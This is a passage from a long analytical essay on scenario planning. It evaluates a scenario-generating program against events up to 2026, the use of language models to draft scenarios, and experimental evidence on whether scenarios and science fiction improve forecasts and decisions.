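The plausibility rules come from research on automatic storytelling, where they make a plot believable. This is worrying because people already overestimate the likelihood of a future whose events are causally linked. The program also rejects sequences with unrelated threads, even though real history contains many of them.

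### What Polyscene produced from 2021 data

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on two subjects, starting each from the situation on 1 January 2021. The first was war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They modelled 65 types of event and classified relations between the countries using a week of news data and other sources. With up to five events per sequence, the program produced eight scenarios in about eight seconds on a laptop.

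Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario. By 1 January 2026, three of those five had actually fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario had fought.

The starting data already rated seven pairs of countries as hostile or tense, including all three pairs that went to war. The program removed two of the seven, Russia with Israel and China with the United States. Removing two at random would have kept all three wars 29% of the time. This is a fairer comparison than picking five pairs at random from all the possible pairs, which would have included all three wars about 2% of the time. The researchers also knew which countries had fought when they published the test, and they had chosen the six countries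 themselves.

Covering an outcome is a much weaker achievement than predicting it. A prediction can fail because it excludes some outcomes, whereas a set that included all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of wars would have covered whatever happened. Polyscene's set was far smaller, so it excluded many combinations. But it gave no probabilities, so a company trading with all six countries would not have known which of the five wars to prepare for first.

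The match is also less close than it seems. Each outcome specifies which pairs are at war and which are at peace, and on a strict reading only one of the eight ever came true, the one with Russia and Ukraine at war and every other pair at peace. When Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in April 2024, the war in Ukraine had been going on for two years, and no scenario in the set combines the two conflicts.

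The stories match events less well than the outcomes do. In the program's version, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. The program keeps the first sequence it finds for each outcome, which is not necessarily the most likely one, so the early events may not be reliable warning signs.

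The second subject was a manufacturer or refiner that depends on one shipping route, with separate tests for the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. The program had to indicate whether the route was closed, whether ships had diverted, and whether the manufacturer had stopped a production line. Each test produced three outcomes.

| Route | What happened by 1 January 2026 | What the program's set included |
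|---|---|---|
| Suez | A stranded ship blocked the canal in March 2021 | The outcome, but the researchers did not count it because they had used the event to set their thresholds |
| Suez | Attacks diverted ships from December 2023 | The diversion, but after a blockage |
| Suez | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 | Nothing |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, closing the port and diverting ships | The closure and diversion in the right order, plus a surge in demand that no source records |
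| Panama | Drought cut traffic from mid-2023, and Maersk moved some cargo by rail | A diversion, but by sea and after a blockage |
| Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | Three outcomes |

The hits at Suez were almost guaranteed. The three outcomes there (a closed route, diverted ships, and both together) cover every possible answer to the first two questions except "nothing happened", so any disruption that did not stop a factory had to match one of them. The stopped factories were the real test, and probably what a manufacturer would most want to know. The program missed them because a stop must follow a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is more than five events.

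The other main limit is that a search cannot find a type of event the analyst left out. In the Panama case, the model contained no railway, so the search could not have found one. Longer sequences can reach more futures, and the number of war outcomes rose from eight to eleven with seven events, but they still cannot add a missing type of event. Godet's morphological analysis has the same weakness.

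Polyscene's clearest advantage is in the process. A script can rebuild the starting situation from new data, and the program can then produce a new scenario set in seconds. Crawford and Wright consider it good practice to revise scenarios as events unfold, and few workshops could meet as often as Polyscene can be rerun.

### Language models as scenario writers

Polyscene produces bare lists of events. Large language models can turn such a list into readable prose, or write the whole scenario from a short request. A model can draft in minutes a story that might take an amateur a month. A group could spend the time saved on criticising drafts, the part of the process that suffered at Emerge.

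Abdelwahed and colleagues object that such stories read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. They cite a 2024 paper on incoherent storytelling and a 2025 test of how often models make things up. Models have improved a lot since then, so contradictions are probably rarer now. Invention is harder to fix, because a scenario writer has to invent. Like Dr Osei's story, a model's draft mixes fact with invention, and readers cannot tell which is which unless someone separates the two and checks the facts.

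It may therefore be better to divide the work. In the 2026 study, simulated experts gave scores rather than stories, and cross-impact balances selected the consistent scenarios. A model could also write up a sequence that Polyscene has checked, but it would have to add motives and details to make the sequence readable, and Polyscene would not have checked those.

Fast drafting may also weaken the group's sense that the scenarios are its own. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* describes this ownership as important for spreading scenarios within an organisation and using them in strategy. Managers who receive four polished stories on the first morning have less reason to argue about what causes what, and both Godet and the Shell planners thought most of the benefit came from that argument. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, wants AI to support rather than replace policymakers'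 judgement. One way to do that is for the group to write its scenarios first, then ask the model for objections and overlooked futures.

Another risk is that if ten hospitals ask the same model the same question, they may all prepare for the same few futures and overlook the same danger. Pérez-Ortiz cites a mildly reassuring study in which language-model assistants improved people's forecasts by 23% without making the forecasts less diverse. But those people were estimating the answers to set questions, whereas a scenario writer also has to choose the questions, and a model's tendencies could matter most in that choice.

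A planner can check for this easily. The hospital could ask a model for the same set 20 times, record who signs the reports and how many suppliers are left at the end of each story, and count the different combinations. If nearly all the stories end with one supplier, that pattern reflects the model more than the market.

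## Do scenarios improve decisions? The experiments and field studies

A scenario set can meet every criterion and still not lead to a better decision. To find out whether scenarios improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who used them with people who did not, which they have rarely done. Crawford searched for tests of how scenario planning affects people's thinking and kept only 16 of 748 publications. These contained 26 studies, about a third of which had a control group that did not use scenarios. Thomas Chermack of Colorado State University co-wrote all six of the articles on quasi-experiments, which are studies without random assignment.

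The studies also measure different things. Some measure people's beliefs about the future or their confidence in those beliefs, others measure their choices, and a few measure how organisations later perform. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a hospital director could change her mind about the software market and still sign the same contract.

### Beliefs about the future

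Scenarios can easily change people's forecasts. Crawford found that in all the quantitative studies of forecasting, people who had read about an increase forecast an increase, and people who had read about the worst case forecast something worse. But the forecasts do not seem to become more accurate. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave several scenarios to students and corporate planners and found no effect on accuracy, and in Tetlock's exercises experts became less accurate.

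Planners who say that scenarios are not forecasts will care more about whether scenarios change how people judge their plans. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) provide the most realistic evidence in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments such as roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies picked the participants for their knowledge of the region. They were typically owners of haulage and consulting firms, transport executives at large companies and managers from public planning agencies.

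Each expert read one of three or four scenarios, watched a video about it and discussed it with others who had the same scenario. The experts then spread 100 points over the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three that would be a waste of money. Next, the groups presented their results to one another, and everyone discussed which investments were useful in most of the scenarios. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before reading a scenario, after working with their own and after seeing them all.

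At an ocean port, the experts judged 15 investments, and 71% of their judgements changed after a single scenario. The changes tended to follow the scenario's content. When an investment was useful in the expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it was wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

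This is reasonable evidence that the experts were thinking about the scenario and not just reacting to the event itself. However, the measure is partly circular. Phadnis and colleagues classified an investment as useful by the votes of the group that had discussed the scenario, so an expert who had become more favourable to a new rail line also helped to classify it as useful. The study also had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Some of the 71% would have changed anyway, since moving one step on a seven-step confidence scale counted as a change.

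The experts who were surest at the start changed their judgements least. At both the port and a state transport department, only about 36% of the judgements held with the highest confidence changed after one scenario. In the state department, almost 70% of the less confident judgements changed. This is partly because of the scale, since someone who already supports an investment with full confidence cannot become more favourable. But it may also mean that a single workshop has little effect on managers who are certain of their view of the business, and these were the people Wack most wanted to reach.

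### Confidence

The evidence conflicts on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence, as advocates often say it does. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Students who read one or more scenarios first, in a session of about 45 minutes, were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's business students, in contrast, widened their forecast ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they became less confident.

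Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence. In the state department, experts were highly certain of 158 of 343 judgements before the workshop and 157 afterwards. At the port, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons why the student experiments disagree. Only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. The experiments may also have measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek asked how confident people were in a single figure, while Schoemaker measured the width of a range. After reading scenarios, a hospital manager could widen the range for growth in scans from 2–4% to 1–6%, yet feel more confident that 3% is the best guess because a scenario explains how it could happen.

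The steady averages in the field could also hide useful changes. By the end of the day at the port, nearly 70% of judgements had changed, so gains in confidence on some investments must have offset losses on others. This would be an improvement if the experts had lost confidence where they were wrong and gained it where they were right. Nobody can check this yet, because the investments have a 30-year horizon.

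### How people rate their own decisions

In several studies, participants rate the quality of their own decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 252 graduate management students. The experiment also tested for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, managers may approve software that reads 95% of scans correctly but reject software that misreads one scan in 20. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did.

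This study is stronger than most because its comparison with other tools shows that the benefit did not come simply from doing some planning. The result on framing is more convincing than the one on decision quality, since framing bias shows up in what people choose. Meissner and Wulf measured quality by the students' own ratings at the end of a one-day facilitated session, and people who have just spent a day on a new and interesting method could easily think they decided well.

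Crawford interviewed three employees who had taken part in scenario planning. All three thought it had been valuable, but none could say how good the results were or how much they had helped the company's strategy. One had since left the company because it was too chaotic, and still described the workshop as good. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but if participants praise scenario planning whatever its results, their praise cannot show that it works.

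A larger set of self-ratings comes from Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*. They surveyed 170 people from ten American organisations before and after a series of scenario workshops, along with 44 people who took no part. The survey has 25 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and it sorts them into five styles. The average scores were:

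| Style | Scenario participants, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| Dependent on others' advice | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

Participants said they had become less likely to put decisions off or rush them, which sounds like an improvement. They also reported a less rational style, which is much less clearly an improvement. The rational style is measured by statements such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way", and another about double-checking sources of information. Bodin and colleagues expected and welcomed this change because they think the rational style makes people search for a single best answer and overlook others. Godet could use the same figures to support his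 complaint about a retreat from rationality.

Either way, the changes are suspiciously large. The survey is meant to measure habits, which rarely change by a whole point on a five-point scale over a few workshops. Participants may have described how they felt in the workshops, or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the research team had also run the workshops and written the scenarios. The comparison group was also quite different from the scenario participants. Its members had volunteered to fill in the survey twice, and they initially scored 0.8 points lower on the rational style. About 41% had been with their organisation for more than ten years, compared with 13% of the scenario participants who reported their length of service.

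Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso point out that a change in style does not make a decision clearly better or worse, so they tried to measure quality. In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (2023), 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students each had ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, with financial and environmental aims in conflict. They then chose between two more concepts. This time, 28 of the 47 also received two future scenarios for each concept, while the other 19 received only the usual figures. After each choice, everyone rated their own decision-making from 0 to 4.

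Compared with the control group, people who had scenarios improved on six of seven practices, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. The largest difference was 0.46 points, for considering uncertainty. Given the size of the groups and how much their answers varied, a difference had to be about 0.7 points to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Some of the apparent gains also came from the control group getting worse. On avoiding bias, for example, the scenario group's score did not change, while the control group's fell by 0.21.

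It is a little surprising that the effect on uncertainty was not clearer, because people who have just read two different futures have an obvious reason to say that they considered uncertainty. Ten minutes may have been too short for the scenarios to matter, and the participants only read them and did not help make them.

### What people choose

Choices are better evidence than self-ratings, and here the results are more encouraging. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several aims and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but it presented the uncertainty to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more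 often.

The difference seems to come largely from attention to worst cases. Someone with a forecast may see a likely catch and a small chance of collapse, and choose the strategy that suits the likely catch. A scenario set describes the collapse separately, alongside the other futures, which makes it hard to overlook. This fits the judgement research, in which people gave more weight to an event once someone had described it explicitly.

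Gong and colleagues show that scenarios make people favour robust strategies, as advocates of scenarios want. This doesn't establish that people with forecasts were choosing badly, because a robust strategy can still be the worse bet. For the hospital, steady training was the worse bet if the law was very likely to let software sign reports.

The third workshop that Phadnis and colleagues ran found a similar shift. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts recommended one of four investment strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to particular projects. The most flexible only set money aside for that kind of infrastructure, so that the agency could choose projects later. Their recommendations were:

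| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift away from particular projects is large for a single day, although half of the recommendations still favoured such projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have wanted to start building whatever the future held, because much American infrastructure was in such poor condition.

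The evidence is weaker than 351 pairs of answers would suggest. Each of the 27 experts gave 13 pairs, and one who came to like flexibility could change all 13, so the sample is closer to 27 opinions. The experts also read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and they learned in the workshop to look for investments that are useful in most futures. Some may simply have learned which answer the exercise favoured. They were not accountable for their recommendations either, so they could freely ask for flexibility that the agency would have to pay for.

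A more recent experiment, Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), used a task with a right answer. People played many rounds of a business simulation in which a strategy that had worked stopped working, and they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy, which matches what happened with the most confident transport experts.

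The simulation lets researchers score the decisions, which is possible in few other studies. But because change was always the right answer, a good score could reflect either good judgement or a general preference for change. Tetlock's experts, who became too ready to expect change after their scenario exercises, would have done well in this game. A fairer version would include some games in which the old strategy recovers after a period of poor results, so that players who switch too early lose.

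All these experiments gave people a choice between existing options, whereas managers usually have to think of their own. A University of Twente dissertation, *Surviving and prospering in challenging business environments*, is one of the few studies to compare scenarios with another common tool for generating options, SWOT analysis, in which a group lists a company's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The dissertation concludes that scenario analysis helps people get past their preference for improving the current business and find very new options. This depends partly on the people involved, because choosing those with particular mental abilities greatly increased the odds of a new idea. The dissertation recommends using both tools because they have different benefits. Very new options are not always good, so the findings support using scenarios when a company is short of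 ideas, but not preferring them in general.

### Company profits

In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied British water companies and IT consultancies and found that those using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. However, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, stronger companies may be more likely to use scenario planning. A profitable water company can pay for a planning department that a struggling one might cut. Good management could also explain both the use of scenarios and the higher profits.

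Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring foresight first and performance seven years later. In late 2008, they asked managers at large European companies how well their company noticed changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. They rated each company by its weakest area. They also asked how complex and unstable the company's environment was, because a company in a calm industry needs less foresight. They called a company "vigilant" if its foresight matched its need, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it fell short, and "neurotic" if it had more than it needed. Only 36% of the companies were vigilant.

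In 2015, the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, against 12% in their industries, which is the source of the claim that they were 33% more profitable. The vulnerable and neurotic companies were 37% less profitable than the vigilant ones, and those in danger were 44% less profitable. The stock-market value of the vigilant companies had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample, a difference Rohrbeck and Kum describe as 200% additional growth.

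They also checked whether well-run companies were simply good at everything. If so, the vigilant companies should already have been ahead in 2008, but the most profitable companies that year were on average less well prepared than the least profitable. This counts in the study's favour but raises another problem, because companies tend to recover after a bad year, while those at the top can only stay there or fall. If the vigilant companies started lower, some of them would have risen by 2015 without any foresight. Recovery alone would probably have brought them back only to average, though, and 63% of the industry leaders of 2015 had been vigilant in 2008.

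These results come from small samples. Of the 467 companies that Rohrbeck and Kum invited, 83 gave usable answers. Profits were available for 70 companies and stock-market values for 42. If about a third of the 42 were vigilant, the 75% average comes from about 15 companies, and a single company that grew by 500% would account for 33 of those percentage points. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference of more than 15% as significant, instead of using a test that accounts for sample size.

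They also looked for causes in interviews and public sources. They report, for example, that a car maker with a foresight team had led its industry in car-sharing and electric motors, while a bank without one had missed mobile payments. But they chose only companies whose later performance fitted their prediction, and they already knew how each had turned out. Companies that prepared well and still fell behind might have described their foresight teams in similar ways.

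Even if foresight did raise profits, that would be little evidence that scenarios do. The survey covered a company's sources of information, networks, culture and organisation as well as its methods, and scenario analysis is only one of those methods. A company could improve its score by sending scouts to Silicon Valley or investing in start-ups. Prepared companies in this sample later did well, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to preparation, let alone to scenarios.

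### Public policy

Governments have no profits to compare, so researchers look for signs that scenarios influenced a policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 sources on how well scenarios work. Robert Lempert, who later helped run the fisheries experiment, was one of the researchers on the underlying study. They found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about scenarios. The study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis was the only one they found that measured effects on an organisation's performance.

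The review also found no study that had checked later whether organisations that used scenarios to choose robust strategies had done better. This is a serious omission because robustness is the main practical promise of scenario planning. The fisheries experiment and the transport workshops have since shown that scenarios can make people choose more robust or flexible strategies, but they have not shown what happens to an organisation that adopts such strategies.

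Most of the positive findings concern learning. In California, managers and others with an interest in a water agency understood the challenge of climate change better after scenario workshops, and changed their views on how to respond. There is less evidence that scenarios influence policy. According to the review, a series of workshops with practitioners and policymakers concluded that foresight had limited relevance to practical policy decisions. A comparison of four exercises on global environmental change found that the main users of climate scenarios were other researchers, who fed them into further models.

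The review gives several reasons why governments find scenarios harder to use than companies do. A company's directors can commission scenarios and act on them, but an environmental problem may involve several ministries, each with its own aims and share of the budget. It can be hard to say who the client is. Scenarios also cannot help much where ministers are judged on next year's results.

Disagreement can continue within a scenario exercise. In a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, van 't Klooster and van Asselt found that participants had three contradictory ideas of what the scenario axes meant. The team never resolved this, and published several reports that treated the axes in different ways. Someone who read only one report would not have known about the disagreement. The Shell tradition treats agreement on the axes as a basis for the conversation, so by that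 standard the exercise failed to achieve much of its purpose.

Two of the comparisons in the review concern surprise. One looked at 20 scenario studies of American national security and found that they mostly extended current worries into the future. The other compared 22 scenario studies and found that only half included a sudden break with the past. All but one of that half used an intuitive process, and none of the model-based studies included such a break. This favours the Shell tradition over formal methods on surprise, which matters a great deal to both. However, the organisations chose their own methods, and an organisation that wants to be surprised may be less likely to commission a model.

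### What a better study would look like

Very few studies follow participants after the workshop, and hardly any compare one scenario method with another. In Crawford's review, nearly all the experiments with students took place in laboratories, typically within a day, while those with professionals took place at work and usually lasted weeks or months. When the results for the two groups differ, we cannot tell whether the participants, the setting or the duration is the cause.

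Researchers have suggested several ways to fill these gaps. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* argues that medicine has faced similar difficulties in testing treatments, and that scenario researchers can borrow its range of study designs. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* recommends careful study of failures, because published success stories do not show the limits of scenario planning or why it works. Goodspeed, writing about urban planning, separates effects on people's thinking from effects on institutions and on the city itself, so that an evaluation does not treat a lively workshop as evidence that the city has improved.

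A study that used these ideas could recruit 256 hospital groups that all have to decide soon how many radiologists to train. A lottery would put 64 of them in each of four groups:

- The first plans as it normally would.
- The second spends two days discussing the best available forecasts.
- The third spends two days in a workshop of the Shell type.
- The fourth spends the same two days on a short version of Godet's methods.

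The second group is essential. Without it, any benefit of scenarios could come from giving directors two quiet days to think about the problem.

Each director would estimate the chance of a few clearly defined events, such as a licence for unsupervised software by a given date, before the two days, just after them and again a year later. These estimates would show whether the directors' beliefs had become more accurate and whether the change had lasted. The researchers would take the hospitals' choices from their budgets and contracts instead of a questionnaire. Three and seven years later, they would compare the cost of a report and the share of results that arrived within a day, using measures published before the lottery.

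The researchers would have to count each hospital once, however many directors took part, because colleagues in the same workshop influence one another. Derbyshire (2022) discusses this choice of unit more generally in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. The choice largely determines the trial's cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups, a trial needs roughly 16/d² organisations in each, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much organisations vary. An effect of half a standard deviation requires 16/0.5² = 64 hospitals per group. An effect half that size, which seems more realistic for a two-day workshop, would require 256 per group, or 1,024 in total.

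Even in a trial of that size, the hospitals' results would not be independent of each other, as patients' results are in a medical trial, because hospitals in one country share the same future. If the law lets software sign reports in 2031, every hospital that halved its training will seem to have chosen well and robust strategies will look expensive, whichever workshop the directors attended. The researchers would need hospitals in several countries, or a mixture of decisions whose results do not all depend on the same law. They could also ask independent judges to score each hospital's plan against futures that did not happen, without telling them which group the hospital was in.

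The lottery would add almost no cost, because governments and foundations already pay for foresight workshops. When more organisations apply than they can help, they could choose at random and offer the rest a place two years later, which would give them a control group until then. Two years is long enough to see whether the directors who attended signed different contracts, though too short to judge a training programme.

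## What has been measured about fiction as a foresight tool

Advocates of using fiction in foresight say that it changes how people feel about a technology, that writing it produces ideas other methods miss, and that it leads to better decisions. Researchers have run experiments on attitudes. The evidence on ideas is mostly historical anecdotes, and there seems to be no direct evidence on decisions.

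### Stories and attitudes

A Dutch experiment published in 2024 used real money to measure the effect of stories. Participants received one or two euros and decided how much to pay into a common fund. The instructions described the payments as taxes for a new nuclear power plant that would make electricity cheaper for everyone. The first 150 people decided without reading a story. They also rated 12 arguments about nuclear power, and the researchers built two stories, of 362 and 288 words, around the most persuasive ones. Both are set in a bleak future, caused by climate change in one and by dependence on imported energy in the other. Next, 75 people read each story and made the same decision, and finally another 150 decided without a story.

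Readers contributed 77% of their money on average, compared with 65% in the first group and 67% in the last. Chance would rarely produce such differences, but the researchers recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. Forty-five people from the first group came back to read a story, and on average they contributed no more than before. The researchers suspect that they remembered their earlier choice, but they were also the only people whose change could be observed directly. No group read the same arguments in a factual article, so presenting them as fiction may have added nothing.

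A survey on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, found less evidence that fiction influences opinion. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who describe it on the website Good Authority, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that they had fiction in mind, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the campaigners' term "killer robots" increased opposition. Neither asking about fiction first nor using the term made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, but asking about fiction first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but do not give its size.

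Two groups of 500 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, by the formula used for the hospital trial, so the average effect of the reminder was probably small. But a reminder is much weaker than a story, and people who had seen *The Terminator* years ago brought its influence to the survey whichever group they were in. The link with heavy viewing is also hard to interpret, because people who already worry about machines may choose to watch more films about them.

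In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter notes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. Interviews and observation can show how campaigners use science fiction, but not how many people it persuades.

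Writing quality may also matter. For *Crafting the “Myths of the Future”*, Coons (2019) wrote four scenarios for a team at an American consumer goods company, and a worse version of each that was shorter, less cohesive and ungrammatical. The readers were 83 members of the team, who had attended a scenario workshop, and 82 people who had not. They filled in a questionnaire, designed mainly for films and video games, about how drawn into the scenario they felt and how natural it seemed. Good writing and attending the workshop both increased this sense of presence. But the team had already worked with the good versions, and the grammatical mistakes alone could have put readers off. The experiment also did not test whether readers who felt more present thought more clearly about the future, and research on detailed stories gives some reason to doubt that they would.

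### Persuasion in the wrong direction

A change in attitude does not show that a story has helped anyone. The Dutch researchers took no position on whether the country needed more nuclear plants, so they could not say whether the people who paid more had chosen better. The two stories contained different arguments but had almost the same average effect, and the researchers concluded that the details mattered much less than the general structure. If they are right, a story with the same structure might win support for a bad project as easily as for a good one.

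Readers can resist a story's influence to some extent. Those who found the main character of the energy-dependence story manipulative paid less, by about 7 to 9 percentage points for each extra point on the rating scale. The story may not have caused this, though, since people who already disliked nuclear power could have been quicker to see manipulation.

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on how dystopian fiction shapes political attitudes. The stories increased support for radical and violent political action, according to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*. Brian David Johnson tells writers of science-fiction prototypes to choose dark problems, and those who do may unintentionally make readers more open to drastic measures.

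Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that narratives are important to planning but do not guarantee its success, and that other people can hijack them. For example, the radiologists' union could use the story of Dr Osei to demand a ban on unsupervised software, and the supplier could use it to argue that doctors make too many mistakes when they overrule the software.

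### Ideas that other methods miss

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of prototyping with ordinary workshops to test whether fiction produces new ideas. In such a test, similar groups would work on the same problem, some by writing stories and others by building a matrix, and judges would rate the ideas without knowing which method produced them.

In *Implementing Sci-fi methodologies for Innovation in companies*, Milletarì and Lanciotti (2022) surveyed 194 employees about a workshop they had to imagine. Employees who thought science fiction would be useful were more willing to generate ideas with it, and their willingness was also related to their colleagues' opinions. About 70% of respondents already liked the genre. Milletarì and Lanciotti conclude that such activities can improve a company's ability to innovate, but a survey about an imaginary workshop cannot show this.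 They recommend repeating the survey with people who have attended a real one.

The other evidence is historical. *Imagining technology* (Turney, 2013), a review of science fiction's influence on technology published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, found that even commonly accepted claims of influence are almost always overstated. Martin Cooper, who led the team behind the first mobile phone, has said that the communicator in *Star Trek* inspired it. But he already worked in the Motorola division that made hand-held police radios, so Turney thinks it more likely that the programme helped Cooper explain the idea.

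The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. But The Week's *Can science fiction spur scientific innovation?* reports that Szilard denied the book had started his thinking about whether nuclear energy was possible. The discovery of the neutron in 1932 was a more direct influence, though Szilard did send passages of the novel to potential backers.

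In both cases, fiction probably helped someone promote an idea they already had. The same happened with the film *Minority Report*, in which a character controls a computer with gestures. The film's technical consultant was already developing such an interface, and the film made it easier to sell to investors. This use of fiction helps an inventor, but not a hospital group that wants to find out what it has overlooked.

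Turney also concludes that science fiction promotes technologies much better than it warns against them. *Brave New World* shaped early press coverage of in vitro fertilisation, but by 2013 the technique had led to five million births. Many stories about nuclear war did not significantly slow the superpowers' efforts to build better bombs. Successful warnings are harder to see than failed ones, and Turney admits that fear of nuclear war may have helped to prevent it. A warning to a hospital's directors may also work better than one to the general public, because the directors can rewrite the contract the next day. Still, this history gives little reason to expect that a frightening story alone will stop a bad decision.

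*Better Made Up* (Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss, 2013), a companion Nesta paper, finds that inventions rarely come directly from stories. Bassett and colleagues built a database of 280 objects from a century of science fiction, such as food pills and synthetic meat, to trace how ideas move between fiction and technology. They think fiction contributes to the common "air" that inventors breathe. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because nobody can observe the same inventors in a world without science fiction.

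### Counting only the hits

Consultants often promote fiction by citing its record of prediction. PwC's *Using science fiction to explore business innovation* tells companies that science fiction has "consistently predicted" technologies, and cites flip phones, tablets and smartwatches from *Star Trek*. *Star Trek* also showed teleportation and faster-than-light travel, neither of which people can do.

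A list of fictional inventions that now exist doesn't show how often such inventions come true. Suppose writers have described 2,000 inventions. A journalist could easily find 20 real ones for an article whether 100 or 1,000 of them exist, so the same list fits a success rate of 5% or 50%. Old wishes make the problem worse, because a vague enough wish with no deadline can never count as a miss. People told stories about human flight, for example, for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

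Some lists of science-fiction predictions include failures. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* mentions an Isaac Asimov story in which nobody would ever climb Everest. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. William Gibson, whose novels popularised the word "cyberspace", has said of science-fiction writers, "We're almost always wrong".

A fairer count chooses the writers first, then includes everything they predicted. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because of any famous prediction. The research firm Arb Research then scored their forecasts. Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time, which is respectable, and Heinlein less often. But the predictions came from their non-fiction, so the count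 provides little evidence of how well stories predict. Clarke's communications satellite of 1945, the most famous example of foresight in science fiction, also appeared in an article.

Scoring old predictions takes judgement. Heinlein, for example, predicted that a radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The scorers first marked this as correct, then changed it to "ambiguous" after a reader objected. Forecasters also have a reason to be generous when they score themselves. Luu, a blogger who has examined the records of several futurists, notes that people often repeat Ray Kurzweil's own claim to be right 86% of the time.

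Even an accurate count of the inventions that fiction predicted would miss their consequences, which are what a prototype aims to predict. The science-fiction author Frederik Pohl wrote that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". The hospital group already expected software to read scans. The story was useful because it suggested that idle radiologists might lose their skill, and a fair count would have to include predictions like this.

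### Better decisions

No published study seems to have compared the decisions of people who wrote or read a science-fiction prototype with those of people who did not. In 2013 Turney asked whether design fictions had influenced later projects, and thought their impact was hard to know. The experiments with a fishery and a business simulation showed that scenarios can change choices, but they did not test whether characters and a plot add to that effect. The Dutch participants made a choice with real money, but there was no right answer that the researchers could score it against.

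Prototypes may still be useful despite this lack of evidence. Hardly anyone has looked for it, and the workshops that companies and armies pay for rarely include a comparison group. A hospital that spends two days on fiction instead of a matrix is therefore relying on arguments for stories rather than on results.

### Experiments in a simulated future

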